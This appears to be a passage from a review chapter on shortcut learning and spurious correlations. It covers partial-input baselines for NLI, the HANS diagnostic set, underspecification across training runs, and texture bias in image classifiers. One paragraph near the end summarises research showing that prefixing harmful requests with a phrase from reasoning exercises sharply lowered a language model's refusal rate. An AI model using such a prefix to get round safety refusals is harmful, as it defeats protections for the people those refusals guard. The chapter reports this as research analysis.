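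Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, tested whether the clues hold in other datasets. They trained hypothesis-only models on one dataset and scored them on others using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random example with a given label above a random example without it (chance is 0.5). A model trained on SNLI scored 0.85 on SNLI, about 0.63 on MNLI and 0.51 on JOCI, a dataset in which programs wrote the hypotheses and people only judged them. A model trained on MNLI scored 0.46 on JOCI, so its clues were slightly misleading there. But both models scored just over 0.6 on SICK, another dataset whose examples people judged but didn't write. The clues can carry over to datasets made in a different way, but the JOCI results show that they don't hold across the whole task, so they still count as spurious correlations.

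Zhang and colleagues also retrained a model that reads both sentences, giving less weight to examples whose label was easy to predict from the hypothesis. With one setting, its accuracy rose from 41.2% to 48.6% on JOCI, fell from 76.2% to 66.7% on an MNLI test set, and barely changed on SICK. These results suggest that the ordinary model had been using the artifacts, which were most helpful on MNLI and misleading on JOCI.

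### The word "not" in an argument test

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, combined a partial-input baseline with an edited test set. In the task they studied, a model receives a claim, a reason and two warrants, and must pick the warrant that connects the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong warrant, that all other search engines redirect to Google, would support the opposite claim.

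BERT's best result in 20 training runs was 77%, only about three points below the average for people without training in the task. This was surprising, because the task requires knowledge about the world and there were only 1,210 training examples. Niven and Kao suspected that certain words in the warrants gave the answer away, and defined three measures for any such cue *k*:

- Its applicability, α, is the number of examples in which *k* occurs in one of the two warrants but not in the other.
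- Its productivity, π, is the share of those examples in which the warrant containing *k* is the right one.
- Its coverage, ξ, is the applicability divided by the total number of examples.

If *c* is the number of applicable examples in which the warrant containing *k* is right, and *n* is the size of the dataset, then

$$\pi_k = \frac{c_k}{\alpha_k}, \qquad \xi_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{n}$$

With two warrants to choose from, a cue is useful if its productivity is above 0.5. The strongest single word was "not", with a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64 over the whole dataset. Choosing the warrant with "not" whenever possible and guessing otherwise would give an accuracy of 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%.

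That is far below 77%, and the rule is almost useless on the test set alone, where a productivity of 0.52 and coverage of 0.77 give an accuracy of about 52%. So "not" alone can't explain BERT's score. Niven and Kao found other cues, including "is", "are" and "cannot", and saw that BERT depended less on the strongest cue than simpler models did.

They next trained BERT on the warrants alone. The best run reached 71%, even though there is no argument to complete without a claim or a reason. Adding the reason raised the best result by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71% and conclude that spurious cues account for the full 77%. This sum is not very convincing, because gains from separate runs need not add up. Median accuracy also fell, from 67.5% with warrants alone to 57.4% with the reason added and 50.3% with the claim added instead.

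Their last experiment gives much stronger evidence. For every example, they added a mirrored copy with the claim negated and the right and wrong warrants exchanged. In one copy, the claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly" and the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is right once and wrong once, so any rule that ignores the claim scores exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original examples, scored 53% at best, with a median of 50.5%.

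This shows that the full model relied on the shortcut, which the warrants-only result could not show. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That seems fair for BERT after training on this small dataset, but the result is little evidence of what the same network could learn from more or better examples.

### Does a model with the whole input use the clue?

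In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) picked SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly. As in a contrast set, their edits changed the correct label, but they edited only the premise.

RoBERTa trained on both sentences correctly labeled 76% to 90% of the edited examples for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% for the sixth, from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a model might not be using the premise, but doesn't prove it.

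Their paper's title is too optimistic, however. The average over the six changes is about 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary SNLI test. Artifacts may explain part of that drop, particularly for the neutral hypotheses, because a hypothesis with an added detail or purpose looks neutral even when the new premise confirms it.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automates this kind of test to apply it to ten datasets. The test takes an example that the model has labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaces the premise with one from another example chosen at random. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the model should switch to neutral. The paper's measure, attentiveness, is the share of predictions that change.

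Models trained on MNLI changed between 47% and 82% of their predictions when the premise was replaced with an unrelated one. In the remaining cases they still predicted entailment or contradiction, which is good evidence that they relied on the hypothesis. Models trained on RTE, an older and much smaller NLI dataset with weaker artifacts, changed 97% to 100% of their predictions. But weak artifacts are not the only reason for high attentiveness. Models trained on a version of SQuAD with some unanswerable questions changed at least 97.6% of their predictions, even though partial-input baselines did very well on that dataset.

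The weakness on MNLI was also easy to fix. Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs, labelled neutral, to the training data of T5-large. Its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples stayed at 89.3%. A model that only counted shared words would also detect that a random premise doesn't match, so the improvement doesn't mean that T5-large had learned to reason about the two sentences.

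### When the baseline fails

A low partial-input score doesn't prove that a dataset is sound, though researchers sometimes treat it as proof. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding a code word to each premise and hypothesis in SNLI. The premise gets A, C or E, and the hypothesis gets B, D or F. The pairs A+B, C+D and E+F mean entailment, and the other six pairs are divided between the other two labels. Neither code word predicts the label on its own, so a model that sees only one sentence can't exploit them, but a model that sees both can score 100% using just the code words.

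Real datasets contain milder patterns of this sort. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. It therefore correctly classified 15% of the 29.9% of examples previously considered hard. Given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the word "camera", the model correctly predicted "contradiction", probably because children in captions usually smile at cameras. A hypothesis-only model also can't detect overlap between the two sentences, which often goes with entailment in MNLI.

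### Newer datasets

Developers now often use language models to write training data, partly because it is cheaper than paying workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's workers had received and had them write new hypotheses for a third of the training premises. A BERT model that saw only the hypotheses scored 96% on GPT-4's, 91% on Llama-2's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on a similar part of the original SNLI.

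The models' hypotheses had patterns similar to those in the workers' hypotheses, but more uniform. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's (88%) than on the human ones, so the two sets evidently share many artifacts. Some of the words that give away the label, such as "couch", came from the examples in the instructions.

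Some papers that introduce newer datasets report this check. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which tests cultural knowledge about Southeast Asia, reports F1 scores of 77 to 88 for two versions of Google's Gemma 3 given both sentences, and 21 to 29 given only the hypothesis. Since chance is about 33, the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models seem to have answered from a prompt without first training on SEA-NLI hypotheses, and a model can't learn patterns specific to a dataset it hasn't trained on. The below-chance score doesn't strengthen the evidence, since a model that always answered "neutral" for lack of a premise would have an F1 of about 17, averaged over three equally common labels. Feng and colleagues also showed that even a properly trained baseline would miss patterns that involve both sentences.

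Pretrained models may also have been trained on the test questions themselves, a problem called contamination that hardly existed in 2018. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) uses "blind" runs, in which models answer questions about pictures without the pictures. In the multiple-choice benchmark it examines, it finds a significant excess of questions on which models do no better with the picture than without it. The excess may come from contamination, from general expectations about what pictures show, or from patterns in the answer options. Only the patterns in the answer options are artifacts in the sense of Gururangan and colleagues, and the size of the excess doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

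### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that the correlation between "cat" and contradiction is spurious, and that the correlation between "amazing" and praise in film reviews is too. The second claim is less obvious, because "amazing" usually does indicate praise. But someone who knows English would not judge a review by that word alone, since the context may negate it or make it sarcastic. Gardner and colleagues define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, carries any information about the label. With two labels, the probability of each label given any one word is then exactly 0.5.

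Their model of how real data depart from this ideal is simple. Suppose that "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but that whoever collects the data discards a negative review containing it with probability *r*. For every positive review that remains, 1 − *r* negative ones remain, so

$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

If *r* is 0.2, the probability is about 0.56. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't bring it back to 0.5, and only makes the imbalance easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues test for it with the statistic

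$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

where *p̂* is the observed share of the label among *n* occurrences of the word and *p*₀ is the share expected without bias. In this example *z* is about 1.1 after 100 occurrences, which could easily be chance, and about 11 after 10,000, which could not.

On SNLI the test flags very many words, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to", which are correlated with the neutral label. To see whether a model had learned these weaker correlations, Gardner and colleagues gave it single words as input. The average probability it assigned to a label was 8 to 15 points higher for the words most strongly linked to that label than for those least linked to it. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

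Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this definition groups very different correlations together. Suppose reviewers happen to like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" indicate praise in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation between "pizza" and praise is also much more likely to disappear when the data change, because it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

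Eisenstein also shows that a word can affect the label without predicting it. Suppose a dataset contains four equally common phrases: "is delicious" and "isn't disappointing", which are positive, and "isn't delicious" and "is disappointing", which are negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, so the data meet the standard of Gardner and colleagues. Yet changing any one word reverses the sentiment. Such balance would be very rare in real text. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) draws a similar distinction and argues that words that affect the label are the more common kind in language tasks.

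Balancing the data is not a complete solution. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a training set of four phrases in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. No single word predicts the label, but a model can memorise the pairs and then be misled by "very good" in "not very good". One could also balance pairs of words, then triples and so on, but balancing every combination would leave the model nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that some default assumptions are worth learning, such as that people are happy to receive a gift.

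The two sides are partly answering different questions. Gardner and colleagues' standard makes sense for a test of language understanding, where a model shouldn't be able to score well by spotting "amazing". Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for predicting which models will fail when the data change, because a model that relies on "amazing" will be right about most new reviews, while one that relies on "pizza" may not be. A statistical test can flag both words, but judging which is likely to remain reliable requires knowledge of the task.

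## Test sets built to contradict a suspected rule

A partial-input baseline can find a shortcut in a dataset, but a model that receives the whole input may not use it. A diagnostic set tests whether the model does. Researchers state the rule they suspect the model follows, then write some examples where the rule gives the right answer and others where it gives the wrong one. A model that relies on the rule should get the first group right and the second group wrong.

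The best-known diagnostic set for language models is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It tests models trained on MNLI.

### Three rules about overlapping words

HANS targets three rules. Each one labels a pair of sentences as entailment because the hypothesis repeats material from the premise.

| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis... | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule wrongly accepts |
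|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise (word overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| is an unbroken run of words from the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

A model can learn these rules from its training data because they usually give the right label there. In MNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right for about 89% of them. The counts were 1,274 against 72 for the subsequence rule and 1,004 against 58 for the constituent rule. Even the pairs that contradict the overlap rule are weak evidence against it, because in 133 of the 261 only the premise has a negation, as in "I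 don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those by adding a rule about "not" and still use overlap for everything else.

HANS has ten templates for each rule, five that support it and five that contradict it, with 1,000 examples generated from each template. One template produces the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The actor ran". Examples for a broad rule never fall under a narrower one, so the hypothesis in a word-overlap example is never a subsequence of its premise.

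Two controls make the test fairer. Every noun is a plausible subject or object of the verbs around it, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it describes something implausible, such as a book reading a student. Hypothesis-only baselines can exploit such clues. Each verb also appears at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction where HANS uses it, so a model trained on MNLI has had a chance to learn that "believed" can introduce a clause as well as an object. HANS merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, "non-entailment", because the difference was often unclear for these sentences.

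### Near-perfect and near-zero scores

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN receives a diagram of each sentence's grammar. Only BERT had large-scale pretraining. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, rule is right | Word overlap is wrong | Subsequence is wrong | Constituent is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
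| DA | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Guessing would give 50% in every HANS column. All four models came close to answering "entailment" every time.

BERT's score depended on the type of sentence. It scored about 50% on clauses that follow words like "if" or "unless", 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% on simple swaps of subject and object. The pretrained network probably had the information it needed for the swaps, though. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier work in which the same network did well at matching verbs to their subjects, and they doubt that fine-tuning on a much smaller dataset erased that ability.

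People find some HANS sentences hard too. Crowd workers scored 76%, even after the researchers excluded 105 of the 200 participants for missing simple control questions, and three linguists scored 97%. But the workers' errors followed a different pattern from the models'. The workers scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on non-entailed ones, while BERT averaged about 97% and 12%, a gap that difficult sentences alone would not produce.

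The three rules would produce these errors, but so would other rules. Every hypothesis in HANS repeats words from its premise, so the set has no low-overlap pairs for comparison. A model that answered "entailment" to any short, simple pair of sentences would get much the same scores. The scores also can't fully separate the three rules, because a model that uses only word overlap fails on all three kinds of example. DA must use only word overlap, since it has no access to word order. BERT doesn't follow any of the rules exactly. It did better on constituent examples than on subsequence examples, although every constituent is also a subsequence.

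Ordinary MNLI text also gives some evidence that overlap matters. McCoy, Min and Linzen found 526 of 9,815 held-out MNLI examples that all 100 of their fine-tuned BERT models got wrong. Some are mislabeled, but others are pairs with high overlap and no entailment. In one premise, a man leaves behind a horse called Whitebelly and borrows Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis swaps the two names.

### Adding counterexamples to the training data

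If the models learned to rely on overlap from MNLI, training them on different data should prevent it. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to MNLI, about 8% of its original size, and retrained all four models. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. ESIM did about as well. DA still scored only 26% on non-entailed word-overlap pairs, as expected for a model that doesn't represent word order, and its MNLI accuracy fell by about six points.

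A model could score 100% by memorising the templates, so in each of five experiments the researchers also withheld six of the thirty sentence types from training and tested the model on those six. The table shows BERT's accuracy on several withheld types after ordinary MNLI training and after training that included the other HANS types.

| Withheld type | Non-entailed pairs | Entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
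| Prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw...") | 25% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Relative clause ("The actors that danced...") | 18% → 84% | 99% → 100% |
| Adverb ("Probably..." or "Certainly...") | 8% → 84% | 100% → 96% |
| Clause after a verb ("said that..." or "remembered that...") | 22% → 98% | 99% → 43% |
| Clause after "unless" or "because" | 50% → 100% | 100% → 3% |
| Passive ("The senators were helped by...") | 0% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

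The top three rows look like real learning, because BERT became much better at rejecting false hypotheses and still accepted true ones. The 100% for "unless" is weaker evidence of learning, since BERT scored only 3% for "because". It was rejecting nearly every clause of this kind, whichever word introduced it.

In two separate experiments on passive sentences, BERT labeled non-entailed passives as entailed after training only on entailed ones, and labeled entailed passives as non-entailed after training only on non-entailed ones. It had apparently learned to give every passive the same label. This new shortcut resembles the one BiDAF learned when Jia and Liang retrained it on paragraphs with a misleading last sentence.

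BERT also scored 100% on subject-object swaps it hadn't trained on. But in the same experiment its accuracy fell from 98% to 20% on true hypotheses that reorder part of a relative clause, so it may have been rejecting most reordered sentences.

The added examples helped somewhat outside HANS. On a separate set of comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

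### One hundred runs of the same model

The 0% on subject-object swaps came from a single fine-tuned BERT and was unusually low. In the 100 fine-tuning runs by McCoy, Min and Linzen described in the background section, accuracy on the swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, even though MNLI accuracy barely varied.

On average, any two runs also gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI examples, and all 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815. Their ordinary test results did not indicate which runs would do well on HANS. Later work has looked for the difference inside the networks.

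Most of the variation between runs was in one of the six parts of HANS, the pairs on which word overlap gives the wrong answer. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 5% to 55%, compared with 1% to 14% where the subsequence rule is wrong and 3% to 24% where the constituent rule is wrong. No run scored above 4% on non-entailed passives. Chance therefore strongly affected how much a run relied on word overlap, but every run failed on some kinds of sentence.

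### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give a general account of such differences. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. If R(f) is the expected loss of a model f on the training distribution, 𝓕 is the set of models the procedure can produce and ε is a small tolerance, those models form the set

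$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : R(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R(g) + \varepsilon \}$$

The models in this set may behave very differently on other distributions. A procedure that measures only R(f) can't distinguish between them, so it may return a model that relies on a shortcut even when the set contains one that doesn't.

In the background section's two-cue numerical example, by contrast, the best in-distribution predictor had to follow the spurious cue. D'Amour and colleagues call that a structural failure. It should affect every well-trained model in much the same way, whereas underspecification should make otherwise identical runs fail to different degrees.

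To test this, they pretrained the large version of BERT five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy on MNLI 20 times. Accuracy on MNLI's matched test set, whose genres also occur in the training data, stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, while HANS scores varied widely. The differences between the five pretrained copies were about five times as large as expected if the pretraining seed had no effect. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was 0.07, so choosing the run with the best MNLI score would not have helped on HANS. On tests with misspelled words, the correlation was about 0.4.

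Could the variation just be noise from a finite test set? Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, shows that ordinary test scores vary mostly for this reason. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times and split the test images into two halves. The runs that did best on one half did almost no better than average on the other. To estimate the real variance between runs, he subtracts the part that would remain if errors on different examples were independent:

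$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(V - \frac{v_1 + \dots + v_n}{n^2}\right)$$

V is the variance of the test error across runs, n is the number of test examples, and vᵢ is the variance across runs of the error on example i, which is either 0 or 1. For the fully trained image classifier, the standard deviation was about 0.15 percentage points before this correction and 0.033 after.

The same reasoning supports underspecification when applied to HANS. The non-entailed word-overlap part has 5,000 examples, and no vᵢ can exceed 1/4, so independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 0.7 points. The standard deviation across the 100 BERT runs was 12 points, so nearly all of the variation must come from real differences between the models.

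Jordan also finds real differences between image models under distribution shift. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the corrected standard deviation was 0.034 points on the standard validation images and 0.257 points on sketches of the same categories. Underspecification therefore occurs in both cases, but the random seed affects these image scores far less than HANS scores. A failure that all runs share may still come from underspecification in the broader sense, because the training method may consistently produce the same one of several equally good rules, which changing the seed can't reveal.

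A HANS score from one run is weak evidence about an architecture. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing several seeds before comparing models.

### Rare counterexamples and larger models

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated why larger pretrained models did better on HANS. They also used PAWS, a diagnostic set that tests whether a model can tell if two questions mean the same thing. Its pairs contain the same words in a different order, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" For PAWS, they trained the models on QQP, a collection of question pairs from Quora. Scores are percentages averaged over five runs.

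| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 39.5 |

Tu and colleagues suspected that the pretrained models were learning from the few training examples that contradict the overlap rule. Such examples form a minority group, meaning those in which the spurious correlation does not hold. They found 727 non-entailed MNLI pairs in which every hypothesis word also occurs in the premise. (The HANS paper's count was 261, presumably because its matching criteria were stricter.)

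To test this explanation, they removed the non-entailed training pairs with the most overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause a comparable drop. This is better evidence for the overlap rule than the HANS scores alone, because changing the link between overlap and the label in training changed the models' behaviour. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the 727 pairs, because 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 examples. Many of these had only partial overlap, and removing them also made overlap a more reliable cue.

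The minority examples also take longer to learn. BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, the usual length of fine-tuning, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth pass. Stopping training when the ordinary test score levels off can therefore leave a model more dependent on the shortcut than it would be after longer training.

About 85% of the 727 pairs are word-overlap pairs, and the models improved most on that type. RoBERTa-base scored 88.5% on the word-overlap part of HANS, 70.0% on the constituent part and 63.9% on the subsequence part. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model generalise from rare counterexamples but doesn't let it extrapolate to patterns it has never seen in training.

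Pretraining helped little on PAWS, although QQP contains 247 comparable counterexamples. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2 in HANS, and their grammar is more complex. When trained directly on each diagnostic set, all the models soon reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS with nearly 12,000 examples. A few hundred counterexamples may be enough for the simple template sentences in HANS but far too few for the more natural ones in PAWS. A good HANS score is therefore weak evidence that a model handles word order well in general.

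### HANS scores and similar tests in 2026

The original result still holds for the kind of model first tested. In *UNMASK*, BERT-base scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on pairs where the two sentences share words but the first does not entail the second. Training that discouraged the model from using patterns found by the *UNMASK* method raised its score on those pairs to 54.3%, but the standard deviation over three runs was almost 19 points.

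Much larger models can also fail when they learn the task from few examples. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small subset of MNLI scored 39.2% and 45.1% on non-entailed HANS pairs. A training method that uses written principles for the task raised these scores to 47.5% and 50.3%, which is far better than the first BERT result but still no better than chance. A small subset of MNLI contains few counterexamples, which may partly explain the low scores.

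A model that answers from a prompt, without fine-tuning, cannot learn the correlations of a particular training set. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, can be used to test whether such models still rely on item length. In four of its languages, a rule based only on length gives the correct label for 72% to 90% of items. Models that used this rule would do better on the items that fit it, but GPT-5.4's accuracy was 9.4 points lower on those items, Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4.5 points lower, and Grok 4.3's differed by only 0.3 points. These results show no sign of a large effect, though the test could miss a small one because only 82 of the 400 items contradict the rule.

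Fine-tuned and prompted models differ in a similar way when words are deleted from the test examples. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that with nouns removed from MNLI, a fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy, while prompted GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3 kept 36% to 56%.

### Answers that follow a grammatical pattern

Prompted models may still have learned shortcuts earlier, when their developers trained them to follow instructions. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn to associate a subject area with the grammatical pattern of its questions. They define a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. "Where is Paris located?" has this pattern, and so does the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" In their leading example, a model answers "France"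 to both.

In a controlled test, researchers took facts of 17 kinds from Wikipedia, such as a place's country or a work's genre, and gave each kind its own sentence pattern. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples. The largest instruction-tuned version, with 13 billion parameters, answered correctly 94% of the time with the training wording and 93% with either synonyms or antonyms. Its accuracy with the training wording fell to 40% when facts were put in the sentence pattern of a different kind.

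The antonym result is the most informative because a prompt with the opposite meaning produced the same answer, so the model made little use of what those words meant. But grammar alone wasn't enough either, since accuracy was only 13% when random words of the right parts of speech replaced the original ones. That low accuracy doesn't fit the Paris example well.

The drop to 40% is harder to interpret, because relying on the pattern may have been the only sensible way to do the task. Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote neutral sentences, for example that one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another. This wording doesn't show whether the answer should be a country or a genre, so the pattern was often the best clue to the kind of answer needed.

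The researchers also tested models they had not trained, using prompts from FlanV2, a public instruction dataset. On a tweet sentiment task, GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms was 69% for prompts they classed as "in-domain" and 36% for "cross-domain" ones. OLMo-2-7B scored 85% and 48%, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both. The researchers call their GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they don't know whether those models were trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models.

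A bigger problem is that they sorted the prompts by whether the model answered the original wording correctly, counting the prompts it got right as in-domain and the rest as cross-domain. Any model that repeats its mistakes when a few words are replaced with synonyms would show a drop from in-domain to cross-domain prompts, whatever caused the mistakes. The OLMo-2 training experiment avoids this because the researchers assigned the patterns themselves.

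To test safety training, Shaib and colleagues sent 1,000 harmful requests to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which refused 40% of them. When they put a phrase from a set of reasoning exercises in front of each request, the refusal rate fell to 2.5%. They attribute the drop to the phrase's grammatical pattern, since those exercises contained no refusals. But a version of the phrase that used synonyms and kept the same pattern lowered the rate only to 35.7%. Most of the effect therefore seems to depend on the phrase's exact words rather than its grammar.

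## Images whose shape and texture disagree

A test similar to HANS checks image classifiers for a suspected shortcut, which is identifying objects by their texture, such as fur or skin, instead of their shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They recorded whether people and networks answered "cat" or "elephant".

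It was not obvious at the time whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard image classifiers, relied more on shape or texture. Many researchers thought that CNNs combined edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. But CNNs could still classify pictures with scrambled shapes, and they did badly on sketches, which have shape but no texture.

### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues used 16 everyday categories, including bear, bottle, car, cat, clock and elephant. They collected 160 pictures of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures. The texture picture for an animal was usually a close-up of its skin or fur. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so the texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. All four networks in the study classified every source picture correctly.

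The researchers first tried silhouettes and edge drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. That result is hard to interpret, because networks trained on photographs may fail on such images just because they look unfamiliar. Images that combine one object's shape with another's texture look more like photographs. The researchers made these with style transfer, an algorithm that adjusts an image until it has the layout of one picture and the texture statistics of another. They made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total, and excluded from the analysis the 80 in which the two categories were the same.

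On each trial, participants saw an image for a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were given neutral instructions and told that there was no right or wrong answer. Ten people took part in the main experiment. Across all nine experiments, the study had 97 observers and 48,560 trials.

The measure is called shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

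Here *n*-shape is the number of images that a viewer assigned to the shape's category, and *n*-texture is the number assigned to the texture's category. Answers that match neither category are not counted, and there can be many of them. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested a ResNet-50, a widely used CNN. Its answer matched the shape for 11.7% of the images and the texture for 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. For about 40% of the images, its answer matched neither.

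In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore the shapes and answer by texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias. A network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, had a texture bias similar to that of its ImageNet-trained counterpart.

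This is good evidence that the networks' predictions depend on texture, but it is less clear that texture is a spurious cue. Elephants have elephant skin, and it is visible in almost any ordinary photograph of one, though not in sketches, cartoons or toys. Of Eisenstein's two examples of words that might signal praise, texture is probably closer to "amazing" than to "pizza". Also, "elephant" is not strictly an error for a cat with elephant skin, since the researchers told people that either answer was acceptable.

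### BagNets and Stylized-ImageNet

Networks may rely on texture because texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. The main evidence for this comes from BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge introduced. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 modified so that each feature depends on only a small square, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, of a 224-pixel-wide image. It pools the evidence from all the squares without using their positions, so it can't recognise an object's overall shape.

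Geirhos and colleagues then built Stylized-ImageNet, a dataset meant to make this strategy fail. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The object's outline mostly survives, but the texture now comes from the painting and carries little information about the object's category. The table gives top-5 accuracy (100% minus the top-5 error).

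| Network | Region each feature can cover | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0 | 10.0 |

Small patches are therefore enough to classify most of ImageNet but not Stylized-ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored 16.4% on Stylized-ImageNet, while one trained on Stylized-ImageNet scored 82.6% on the ordinary photographs. The second network had started from weights already trained on ImageNet, which makes its score a little less surprising.

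Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The architecture was unchanged, so the texture bias must depend heavily on the training data. The researchers used different style-transfer algorithms for the training and test images to make sure that the network hadn't just got used to one kind of artificial image.

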